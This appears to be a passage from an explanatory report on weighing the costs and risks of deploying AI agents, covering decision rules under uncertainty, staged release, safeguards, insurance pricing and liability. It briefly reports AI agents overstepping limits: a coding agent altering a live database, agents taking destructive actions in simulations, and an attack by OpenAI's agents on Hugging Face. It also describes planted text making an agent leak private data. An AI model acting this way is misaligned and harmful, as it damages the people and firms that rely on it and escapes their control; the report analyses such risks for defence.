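| Wait | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 million |

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recommend first rejecting any option that is dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. For example, deploying with limits but without backups might also earn $6 million but lose $15 million if attackers exploit a flaw, so the company can reject it without knowing any odds. None of the three options in the table dominates another. Dominitz and Manski say no single rule is best for choosing among the remaining options.

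If the company can estimate the odds, it can compare expected values. At a 10% chance of an exploited flaw, wide deployment is worth $6 million on average and limited deployment $5 million. At 20%, wide deployment is worth $2 million and limited deployment $4 million. The best choice changes from wide to limited deployment at about 13%, and from limited deployment to waiting at 60%.

A company with no estimate could treat a flaw and no flaw as equally likely, which would favour limited deployment. But if it lists flaws in email and flaws in web browsing as separate cases with the same payoffs, the assigned chance of a flaw rises from one half to two thirds. Waiting then becomes the best choice, although nothing about the agent has changed. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, rejects assigning equal odds as essentially arbitrary.

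Maximin and minimax regret can both be used without knowing the probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is waiting. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is limited deployment. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same case. Wide deployment has a regret of $30 million if there is a flaw, waiting has a regret of $10 million if there is none, and limited deployment has a regret of $4 million either way. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

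The company could instead set a fixed ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of losing more than $20 million. It could then deploy the agent widely only if it could show that the chance of an exploited flaw was below 1%. The ceiling protects against ruin but doesn't account for benefits. At a 1.1% chance, the company would have to reject wide deployment even if a sound agent were worth $1 billion. The company would also need another rule to choose among the options that stay under the ceiling.

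### Robust choice across several models

A robust choice does reasonably well under several forecasts. Suppose three risk models put the chance of an exploited flaw at 2%, 10% and 30%, and the company can't tell which is right. The table shows the expected net benefit under each model.

| Option | 2% chance | 10% chance | 30% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy widely | $9.2 million | $6 million | −$2 million | $5 million |
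| Deploy with limits | $5.8 million | $5 million | $3 million | $3.4 million |
| Wait | $0 | $0 | $0 | $9.2 million |

Limited deployment is the robust choice because it makes money under all three models and has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the best result under the most pessimistic model, so a company that applies maximin to the models should deploy with limits, while one that applies it to the outcomes should wait. Anyone who proposes planning for the worst case should say whether they mean the worst outcome or the most pessimistic credible forecast.

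Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, use computers to make such comparisons on a much larger scale. According to Farber, they test each plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, then redesign and retest it. The company might find that limited deployment fails only when attackers reach the payment system, and remove the agent's access to that system.

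These methods cover only the models on the list. Manski and others earlier applied minimax regret to climate policy using six climate models. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, acknowledge no good reason to think any of the six is correct. They propose weighting each possibility from 0 to 1 by how seriously to take it. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to 1, and one can go to a residual state that stands for everything nobody has listed.

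Suppose the company gives a weight of 0.9 to a sound agent, 0.1 to an exploited flaw and 0.05 to the residual state. Without the residual state, wide deployment is worth $1 million more than limited deployment. If an unlisted surprise would make wide deployment between $10 million and $50 million worse than limited deployment, its weighted cost is between $0.5 million and $2.5 million, so the company can't rank the two. If the difference would be at least $25 million, the weighted cost is at least $1.25 million and limited deployment is better. The company can therefore allow for unknown dangers without describing them, but it still has to choose a weight for them, which Dominitz and Manski admit may be difficult.

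### Whether officials can avoid assigning odds

Farber argues that officials often can't estimate reliable probabilities for catastrophes, because these events are rare or unprecedented and arise in complex systems. When two credible models give very different forecasts, the disagreement is a sign that nobody understands the system well, and both models may be wrong.

One of the methods Farber favours for such cases is α-maxmin. An official chooses the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, and a number α between 0 and 1 that expresses pessimism. The score for each option is

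α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

Farber likes this method because it requires only simple arithmetic and leaves the main value judgement to elected or appointed officials instead of hiding it in experts' calculations. In the company's example, however, α has the same effect as the probability of a flaw. Wide deployment scores highest if α is below about 0.13, and waiting scores highest if it is above 0.6. An official who refuses to estimate the probability but sets α at 0.2 will make the same choice as one who estimates the probability at 20%. With more than two outcomes, the method differs from expected value only because it ignores every outcome between the best and the worst.

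*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues that officials assign probabilities whether or not they admit it. Every policy, including doing nothing, is a bet that its benefits will exceed its costs. A person who claims not to know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway but takes the train must think the chance is small.

Phillips-Robins also uses a Dutch book argument, which holds that people whose bets violate the rules of probability can be guaranteed to lose money. For example, someone might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a disaster happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They have paid $1.20 and will receive $1 either way. An obvious objection is that a sensible person can refuse such bets. Phillips-Robins replies that a policymaker can't refuse to choose a policy, and society suffers if the choice is wrong.

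Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities but denies that this makes the probabilities worth acting on. His two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and an observer could infer probabilities from those. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom both writers quote, made a similar point: a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on that number.

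A choice also reveals less than Phillips-Robins suggests. If the company deploys with limits, an observer who assumes that it maximises expected value can infer only that it puts the chance of a flaw between 13% and 60%. For the same reason, the company may not need an exact estimate. If its experts agree that the chance is between 20% and 50%, limited deployment has the highest expected value throughout that range. The dispute matters more if the range is 5% to 30%, because the best choice then depends on whether the chance is above or below 13%.

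Phillips-Robins wants officials to explain in writing why a numerical result is plausible, because a tiny, uncertain probability of an enormous loss can dominate a calculation. Vermeule, in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that sometimes no such explanation exists. An agency may have good reasons to make some decision but no reason to prefer one option, and then even a coin flip can be rational. This is a fair objection to demanding a reason for every choice, but an agency can still publish the range of odds it considered and the point at which its decision would change. Critics could then challenge the range, which they can't do if the agency says only that the risk is unknown.

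### When precaution makes sense

The weakest version of the precautionary principle is that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers this version sensible. Stronger versions, including maximin, call for aggressive action against extreme threats even when nobody knows their probability.

Phillips-Robins objects that maximin would require a regulator to reject a drug that would probably save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that trials had missed a serious danger. But the example gives the odds, and maximin's defenders recommend it for cases where the odds are unknown. Sunstein makes the same reply to economists who say maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. The reply has limited practical value, since Sunstein also thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the odds and can usually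 give at least a range.

A more practical objection is that allowing a technology and restricting it may both risk catastrophe. Phillips-Robins points out that research on dangerous viruses could help stop a pandemic or start one, and that AI could cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. Telling a regulator to avoid the worst case does not help if the worst case is equally bad under every option.

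Precaution can also create new risks in less dramatic ways. The company's payoffs are all measured against waiting, so waiting always scores zero and maximin rules out any deployment that could lose money. Suppose a wave of invoice fraud is also possible, and would cost the company $12 million if it waits but only $5 million if a limited agent checks the invoices. If the company compares total losses instead, the worst outcome is −$12 million for waiting and −$5 million for limited deployment, so maximin favours limited deployment. Minimax regret gives the same choice under either baseline, because changing the baseline shifts every option's payoff in a given case by the same amount and leaves the regrets unchanged.

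The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin. He thought it suitable when the odds are unknown or extremely uncertain, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no information about the odds, it is clearly sensible to give up a possible extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

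Sunstein accepts this reasoning but points out that real precautions usually require larger sacrifices. Eliminating the worst risks of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that spent heavily on preventing one potential catastrophe might have nothing left to prevent very bad events that are 90% likely. In his earlier article *Maximin*, he concludes that following the rule is generally likely to reduce well-being, and warns that regulation can prevent "miracles", improbable but enormous benefits.

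Sunstein argues that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's and avoiding it requires giving up little. Decision-makers can often check these conditions without knowing the odds. In the company's case, moving from wide to limited deployment reduces the worst loss by $26 million and gives up at most $4 million in gains, so it is a good precaution. Moving from limited deployment to waiting reduces the worst loss by only another $4 million and gives up as much as $6 million. The case for waiting is weak unless a $4 million loss would bankrupt the company. Sunstein still considers strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when delaying them to gather more information would be imprudent.

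### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile even for a company that isn't especially cautious, if it will soon know more and can't reverse a decision made now. Suppose the company plans for two years, with the same payoffs each year and a 20% chance that the agent has a flaw. After one year, the company will learn whether it does. If it then deploys widely only when there is no flaw, its expected net benefit in the second year is 80% of $10 million, or $8 million. The table compares four plans, without discounting.

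| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy widely with no way to stop | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Deploy widely and stop if there is a flaw | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| Wait, then deploy widely if there is no flaw | $0 | $8 million | $8 million |
| Deploy with limits, then widely if there is no flaw | $4 million | $8 million | $12 million |

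If wide deployment is irreversible, perhaps because the company would dismiss its purchasing staff, waiting is better by $4 million, even though wide deployment has a positive expected value. Waiting costs $2 million in the first year but adds $6 million in the second. If the chance of a flaw were only 10%, deploying immediately would be worth $12 million and waiting $9 million. Waiting is better than irreversible deployment whenever the chance is above about 14%, so the company can use this comparison with only a rough estimate of the chance.

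Being able to stop raises the value of wide deployment from $4 million to $10 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $6 million to keep enough staff to take over from the agent. But the best plan is limited deployment, which earns money in the first year and keeps the later choice open.

Limited deployment may also be the only way to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, points out that a firm that waits learns nothing about how the technology works in its own organisation. If the company in the example learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same odds a year later. Its best choice would then be limited deployment, worth $4 million, so it would have gained nothing by waiting.

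The value of a trial depends heavily on the share of flaws it reveals. With no information, the best choice in the second year is worth $4 million, and with perfect information it is worth $8 million. Suppose a year of limited deployment reveals half of all flaws. If the company deploys widely whenever it has found none, the second year is worth 0.8 × $10 million − 0.1 × $30 million, or $5 million. A trial that finds half the flaws therefore adds $1 million, a quarter of the $4 million added by one that finds them all.

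*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that the value of information also depends on the decision rule. A company that applies maximin to the outcomes in the original one-year example would pay nothing for a perfect test. Without the test it would wait and get zero, and its worst outcome with the test is also zero, because the test might find a flaw. This is a serious weakness in maximin, because it gives a cautious company no reason to find out whether it needs to be cautious.

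### A limited release before full approval

A regulator deciding whether to allow a new AI system faces a similar choice. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) contrasts two earlier economic models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which favours delay. In Gans's model, society learns by using AI, which can favour faster adoption if adoption is reversible. In the paper's own model, the regulator chooses how many people use the system while society learns.

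Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, sets out a model with one developer, N identical households and two periods. Let u be the value of the system to a user, i the expected harm to that user, and e the expected harm that each additional user causes to every household and to the developer. Immediate release to everyone is best for society if

u − i ≥ (N + 1)e

Suppose there are a million households, u − i is $50, and e is a hundredth of a cent. Each user gains $50 but causes about $100 of harm in total, so society loses about $50 per user. An unregulated developer would still release the system to everyone, because it counts only its own hundredth of a cent of that harm.

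A test on a small group may show that the harm is lower than expected. In the model, a test with n users produces useful information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α is below 1. Suppose κ is 10,000, α is 0.5, and the information would be worth $500,000 to society on average, because the regulator could then approve a system that turned out to be safe. If both periods count equally, the net value of the test is

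$500,000 × √(n/10,000) − $50 × n

The expected gain minus the expected harm is highest with 2,500 users. A test of that size has a 50% chance of producing information, for an expected gain of $250,000, and causes $125,000 in expected harm. A test on 10,000 users would be certain to produce information, but the expected harm would cancel out the gain.

In the model's best policy, the regulator first either allows full release immediately or limits the system to a test group of the best size, and then uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. Taxing the developer for the harm it causes works less well if the developer is more optimistic than society, because it expects to pay little tax and releases too much. The regulator could correct the tax for this optimism if it knew the developer's beliefs, but the developer could feign pessimism to lower its tax. Limited liability further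 weakens taxes on actual harm because the developer doesn't have to pay for the largest losses. A cap on the number of users works even if the developer is more optimistic than society, hides its beliefs or has limited liability.

Staged release is already in use. Guerreiro and colleagues note that more than 50 financial regulators have let firms test products on limited groups of customers, following a British programme that began in 2015. They also cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. In their model, developers sometimes run such tests voluntarily, but with more users than is best for society.

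The result depends on several strong assumptions. The regulator has to know the expected harm to society and act in society's interest, but Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to measure and that large firms may influence their regulators. The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users and that a withdrawn system does no further damage. Both are doubtful for agents with internet access. A single test user's agent could start a cascade, and withdrawing the agent would not recover files it had already leaked.

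A small test can also miss the most serious dangers. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing among 2,500 users, but it would affect about 100 people after release to a million. Attackers may not appear during the test either. The attacker in the earlier example needed to reach 12,500 agents to break even, so a test with 2,500 users would not be worth attacking. A regulator can reduce both problems by paying experts to attack the system during the test and by raising the number of users in several steps. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Koh and Sanguanmoo supporting user limits that change over time when the regulator is unsure how firms learn.

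## What safeguards and insurance cost and what they save

A company that decides to deploy an agent with limits still has to choose the limits. Each safeguard is a purchase. It costs money, staff time or lost benefit, and it is worth buying if it avoids at least that much in expected losses. Xu and colleagues give the condition for intervening before an agent acts:

expected loss without the safeguard − expected loss with it ≥ added cost of the safeguard

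They assume that a human review costs $20 for an agent that only reads documents, with an average of $2,000 in assets at stake, and $220 for one that handles financial operations, with an average of $250,000 at stake. If a review would save all of those assets, the $20 review pays for itself when the chance of failure is at least 1%, and the $220 review when it is at least about 0.09%.

### Four safeguards for one agent

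Suppose an agent makes 5,000 payments a year, 1% of them are wrong, and the company loses the full amount of each wrong payment. The agent makes 4,500 small payments averaging $500 and 500 large ones averaging $15,500, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A person can check a payment for $45 and catches 80% of errors. Checking every payment would cost $225,000 and avoid only $80,000. A check is worth its cost if

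0.01 × 0.8 × payment ≥ $45

or when the payment is at least $5,625. If all the large payments exceed that amount, checking only those costs $22,500 and avoids $62,000.

Approval also takes time, and any benefit lost to the delay is part of its cost. If one approval in ten makes the company miss a 1% discount for early payment, the delay costs an average of 0.1% of each payment, and the threshold rises to about $6,430. Delay matters much more for an agent whose main advantage is speed. For example, an agent that answers customers at night loses most of its value if its replies have to wait until morning for staff approval.

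People who see one harmless request after another may also stop reading them carefully. Suppose a reviewer who must approve all 5,000 payments catches only 40% of errors. Checking everything then avoids $40,000 in losses, which is less than checking only the large payments would avoid, and costs ten times as much. The 40% is invented, but a company can measure its own rate by planting false invoices at different workloads. The alert rule that Xu and colleagues propose can reduce approval fatigue by interrupting a person only when the estimated chance of failure is high and the next action is hard to reverse.

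Narrower permissions, reversible actions and spending limits can replace some approvals. The table adds one of each, with invented costs and effects. Its figures are based on the assumption that each safeguard removes a fixed share of the loss remaining after the safeguards above it.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Loss avoided if used alone | Loss avoided after those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments only to approved suppliers | $8,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
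| One-day hold, so staff can cancel | $10,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Daily spending limit | $2,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Human approval of large payments | $22,500 | $62,000 | $16,740 |

Each safeguard is worth buying on its own, and approval prevents the most loss. But once the company has the other three, adding approval would cost $22,500 and prevent only $16,740 in losses, so the company should leave it out. It would then spend $20,000 on safeguards and expect to lose $27,000, for a total of $47,000 instead of $100,000. If the supplier list and the hold mostly stop the same errors, more of the loss would remain, and approval could be worth its cost. A safeguard's value also depends on the AI model. For example, OpenAI's confirmation policy prevented far more unwanted outcomes with an older model than with a newer one.

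Removing a permission sometimes prevents a whole type of attack. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that can read private data, encounter untrusted content and communicate with outsiders. An attacker can use planted text to make such an agent send out the private data. Filters catch about 95% of known attack patterns, but the only sure defence is to remove one of the three abilities. The agent then loses whatever it needed that ability for, which may be most of an email assistant's value.

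### Pricing what remains

Safeguards leave some risk, which the deployer can keep or insure. Xu and colleagues consider a deployment acceptable when

benefit ≥ premium + cost of controls + remaining risk

They calculate the premium as

Premium = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR95(L)

where L is the loss the customer can claim, θ is a markup on the expected loss, and λ sets an extra charge for the tail. The tail charge helps the insurer hold enough capital for very bad years.

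In the paper's example, a coding agent changes a company's live database without a trial run. The paper estimates a 22.1% chance of failure and a loss of $29,200 if it fails, for an expected loss of $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which is the expected loss plus a 5% markup, 0.3 (λ) times the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (CVaR95), and a $50 fee. But the paper's CVaR95 of $18,327 is too low. If 22.1% of cases are failures, the worst 5% are all failures, so their average loss must be at least $29,200. The premium should therefore be at least $15,586.

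The method prices each task separately because the same command can be harmless on a test system and ruinous at a bank. Fixed rules score each of the agent's actions, mainly by how hard it is to reverse, and an action that changes nothing scores zero. The rules then estimate a loss from the scores and the customer's assets.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of pricing insurance for AI agents on 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price for every customer differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700, while a price based on the record of the agent's actions in each task differed by $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. In the simulation, those customers stopped buying insurance, which raised the price for everyone else.

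More accurate prices alone did not reduce losses, which fell only when the estimates were also used to decide which tasks to review. On 1,000 records of real coding agents, reviewing 18.8% of tasks cut CVaR95 by 72%, to about $3,100. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of tasks and left CVaR95 at about $5,000.

Neither headline number is strong evidence about real insurance. The simulation generated each agent's actions from the task's true chance of failure, so a score based on those actions unsurprisingly recovered that chance well. On 5,000 real coding records, the score had an AUC of only 0.637, meaning that a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network trained on the agents' tool use reached 0.676, so better scoring may not help much without richer records.

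The 72% figure is based on real agents but invented customers and losses. The same rules estimated both the loss that triggered a review and the loss the review avoided, on the assumption that reviews work. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but was checking answers already filled in, and fully endorsed the reasoning behind the estimated loss in only 53.7% of cases. Xu and colleagues had no real insurance claims to test against, and they present the results as a way to compare policies rather than set premiums.

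The method also excludes much of what makes internet-connected agents risky. It applies only to agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because general-purpose agents have no comparable history on which to base a price. Xu and colleagues advise insurers not to cover losses from planted instructions unless the customer followed specified controls.

### Reserves and risk scores

A rule applied to each task separately can let many small risks add up. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) instead gives an agent a reserve that shrinks as the agent acts. Before each risky action, software makes a cautious estimate of how much greater the loss could be than with a safe alternative, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve. If the reserve is large enough, the software deducts the estimate and allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the safe alternative. The deduction is permanent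 even if nothing goes wrong.

Chen tested this in a simulation of five customer-service cases. Wrongly refusing a customer counts as a loss, so blocking everything still incurs losses. The second column weights actions by how much authority they involve.

| Reserve | Share of authority the agent could use | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
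| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A fixed limit on each action allowed 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287. A reserve of 700 allowed slightly more, with about half the loss. Raising the reserve from 400 to 700 adds $95 in losses, which is worthwhile only if the additional actions are worth more than that. Chen does not estimate their value.

A small increase in the reserve can also cause a large jump in losses. In a database test, a reserve of 6,250 prevented every destructive action, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, agents carried out a destructive action in 53.3% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947. A deployer should therefore find out what its most dangerous action would cost and keep the reserve below that. The system charges nothing for reading data, and Chen says it does not protect against stolen credentials or fully prevent data leaks.

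*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a simpler tool that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A language model rates the action on dimensions such as privacy and fairness, and people can correct the ratings. The score is the weighted average of these ratings. Under the sample thresholds, actions that score below 30 go ahead automatically and those that score above 60 go to a person.

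AURA's score is not in dollars, so a deployer can't compare it with the cost of a review. Because the score is an average, it can also hide a serious danger. An action with the maximum rating of 1 for privacy and 0.1 on nine other equally weighted dimensions scores 19 and goes ahead. Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how concentrated the risk is, which would be 54 out of 100 here. They recommend reviewing such actions, but their sample thresholds use only the average. AURA is more useful for finding actions that need a closer look than for deciding how much to spend on them.

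### What insurance changes

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a certain premium. The premium is usually higher than the expected loss, but insurance can still be worth buying for a firm that would not survive a bad year. A payout does not restore a deleted database. An analyst who deducts the premium from an agent's benefits should then deduct only the uncovered losses, because deducting the insured losses too would count them twice.

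Insurance can raise or lower the number of losses. Insured firms may become careless, a problem called moral hazard, so policies usually leave part of each loss with the customer. Insurers can also demand precautions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers founded the main body that drafts American fire codes.

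Failures that hit many customers at once are much harder to insure because adding more customers does not average them out. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, premiums with a λ of 0.3 covered the insurer's claims and costs in only 23.8% of runs. A λ of 1 raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover at the higher price.

The tail charge would be prohibitive for the firm in the worked example. A one-in-200 chance of a $100 million disaster has an expected cost of $500,000 a year and a CVaR95 of $10 million. With a 5% markup and a λ of 0.3, the premium for that disaster alone would be about $3.5 million, over ten times the agent's net benefit of $310,000. That premium is too high if different firms' disasters are independent, because the insurer could use the same capital to cover many customers. The insurer would need far more capital if one faulty model could cause all the disasters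 at once.

### What insurers exclude and offer

Some insurers have prepared to stop covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that these exclusions remove coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model seems to fit this definition, but Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Verisk is also considering a separate exclusion for agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed a much broader exclusion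 for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. These figures probably overstate how much cover customers have lost. AIG, for example, has permission to use an exclusion but doesn't currently plan to. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes an expert who expects rapid adoption, but says the extent may not be clear until customers renew their policies.

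Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep covering AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that they were mostly clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. But cyber policies usually pay only after a security event such as unauthorised access, so they may not cover a company that gives an agent access to its network if the agent then exposes confidential data. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once and for costly decisions by agents that worked as designed.

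Someone harmed by an AI agent may be better insured than the agent's operator. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the UK law firm Stewarts, uses the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an example. A typical cyber policy covers a break-in whether the intruder is a person or software, so the victim could probably claim. The operator's cyber policy would not automatically cover its liability to the victim, and its professional liability policy would generally pay only if the operator had done something wrong.

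A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues list policies from the start-ups Armilla (up to $25 million) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC (up to $50 million). The reinsurer Munich Re also covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that other insurers' exclusions create opportunities for such companies.

Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 threats. Of the positions that public materials took on these threats, 52.7% were claims of cover, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% were exclusions. The researchers relied mostly on marketing rather than contracts, so policies would probably cover a smaller share of threats than these figures suggest. None of the products covered the combined losses that many customers would suffer if a model they shared failed.

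CSIS cites an assessment that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. It gives two different lists of the three, but both include the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' inability to see how customers use AI. Better records of agents' actions could help with the second problem but not the first.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

Limited liability means that a company's owners normally can't lose more than they have invested in it. If a disaster has probability p and causes a loss L, a firm with assets W expects to lose only

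p × min(L, W)

This is why the firm in the worked example, which can lose at most $5 million, counts the one-in-200 annual chance of disaster as an expected loss of only $25,000 a year. It values the agent at $285,000 a year, while society loses $190,000. The firm would go ahead unless the chance of disaster exceeded 6.2% a year, 20 times the 0.31% at which society breaks even.

Limited liability also distorts the choice of safeguards. A $100,000-a-year backup system that halved the chance of disaster would save society $250,000 a year but the firm only $12,500, so the firm would not buy it. The firm would not buy full insurance either, because that would cost at least $500,000 a year and save it $25,000. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof because a court can't collect more money than the firm has.

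The AI developer may not make up the difference. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $60,000 a year could recover at most $60,000 under the contract, except for intellectual property claims. Outsiders who haven't signed the contract could try to sue the developer, but they would have to show that it was legally responsible.

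### Strict liability, compulsory cover and public backstops

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the firm was careless, so a firm that expects a court to find its precautions reasonable may count the disaster as costing it nothing. Strict liability makes the firm pay for the harm its agent causes even if it was careful. This works well for losses the firm can afford, because the firm has a reason to count all of them. For the $100 million disaster, strict liability raises the firm's estimate of its own cost from zero to at most $25,000.

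Under strict liability, victims must still prove which agent caused the harm, which is difficult when a failure has passed through several companies. The rule can also discourage useful deployments, because the firm pays for harm to outsiders but isn't paid for many of the benefits they receive.

Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay in advance for harm that exceeds its assets. Massachusetts introduced it for drivers in 1927, and almost every other US state followed. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear industry's. If the firm in the example had to buy full cover at $500,000 a year, it would abandon the agent, which would be the right result for society.

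The main objection to compulsory cover is that insurers may not sell enough of it. If the law required only $50 million of cover, the premium would be at least $250,000. The firm would still risk its own $5 million on the rest of the loss, at an expected cost of $25,000. At the lowest premium, it would expect to gain $35,000 and would deploy the agent, although a disaster would leave $45 million of harm unpaid. If the law required $100 million of cover and nobody sold such a policy, it would effectively ban even agents with large net benefits. Compulsory cover also gives insurers power over safety standards, and CSIS acknowledges the concern that insurers are not democratically accountable.

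With a public backstop, the government pays losses above a set amount. The United States created one for nuclear accidents in 1957 and another for terrorism in 2002, after private insurers were unwilling to cover the largest losses. A backstop can compensate victims even when thousands claim at once.

But a free government backstop subsidizes the firm. Suppose the firm pays $250,000 a year to insure the first $50 million of the disaster, and taxpayers cover the rest. The firm gains $60,000 a year, but taxpayers lose an average of $250,000 a year, so society is still $190,000 a year worse off. The government could charge the firm for the guarantee, but it would find the risk as hard to estimate as a private insurer would. Leung and colleagues compare six ways to cover shared failures and consider moral hazard greatest under a government backstop, so they would require firms and insurers to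 keep part of the loss.

The nuclear model is also hard to copy. CSIS, which wants Congress to prepare an AI backstop in stages, notes that the US nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator. AI agents run at thousands of companies, and their models can change several times a year.

Leung and colleagues expect private measures to come first, such as limits on payouts for any one AI provider's failure and pools in which similar firms insure each other. Investors could also take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a specified event, but there is no agreed event for AI. A two-hour outage might cost very little, while an unnoticed fault in a model that stayed online could cost billions.

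## How governments weigh agent deployment

A public backstop would make taxpayers responsible for the worst failures of AI agents. Even without one, governments have to weigh agents' risks because they regulate private firms and decide whether their own offices should use agents. The United States has written instructions for evaluating costs and benefits in both cases, but an official could follow either set and still miss a rare, very large loss.

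### Circular A-4

US agencies have to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how in Circular A-4 of September 2003. OMB (2023) replaced it with a new version in November 2023, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that agencies had to use this version for proposed rules from March 2024. According to the White House list of OMB memos, the new version was withdrawn and the 2003 text reinstated on 12 February 2025, so an agency that proposed a rule on AI agents now would follow the 2003 instructions.

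The two versions discount future losses at different rates. Under the 2003 text, agencies calculate their results at both 3% and 7% a year. The 2023 text lowered the main rate to 2%. The table shows the present value of a $1 billion loss at each rate.

| When the loss occurs | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | $935 million | $971 million | $980 million |
| In 10 years | $508 million | $744 million | $820 million |
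| In 50 years | $34 million | $228 million | $372 million |

The discount rate greatly affects how much weight harm to later generations receives. A loss 50 years away counts for 11 times as much at 2% as at 7%. The rate makes little difference for a faulty model update that does its damage next year.

Agents can also do harm abroad. Under the 2003 text, agencies focus on effects on people in the United States and report foreign effects separately. CPAC, the group behind the Conservative Political Action Conference, objected that the 2023 text included global benefits even when a rule's costs were domestic. Suppose a rule costs US firms $10 million a year and prevents $6 million of damage in the United States and $7 million elsewhere. Its benefits exceed its costs only if the agency counts the damage prevented abroad.

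For rare disasters, the treatment of uncertainty matters more than either difference. The 2003 text requires a formal analysis of probabilities only for rules with yearly effects of at least $1 billion. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, agencies use the scenarios that Farber criticised for lacking instructions. A lower discount rate can't fix this, because a disaster assigned a probability of zero has an expected cost of zero at any rate.

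### Deployments that no rule triggers

Circular A-4 applies when a government agency proposes a rule. A company can give an AI agent access to its bank account without any such proposal, so no official has to estimate the harm. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) argues that catastrophic risks escape cost-benefit analysis in the United States mainly for procedural reasons like this one.

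The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews agencies' analyses and can suggest changes, but it has very little influence over which problems agencies take up. Courts, Congress, the president and interest groups have much more, and none of them has to consider whether a different rule would have done more good. The law also requires an agency that issues a rule to collect data, give reasons and invite comments, and opponents can then challenge the rule in court. An agency that does nothing has none of these duties, and courts almost never force it to act.

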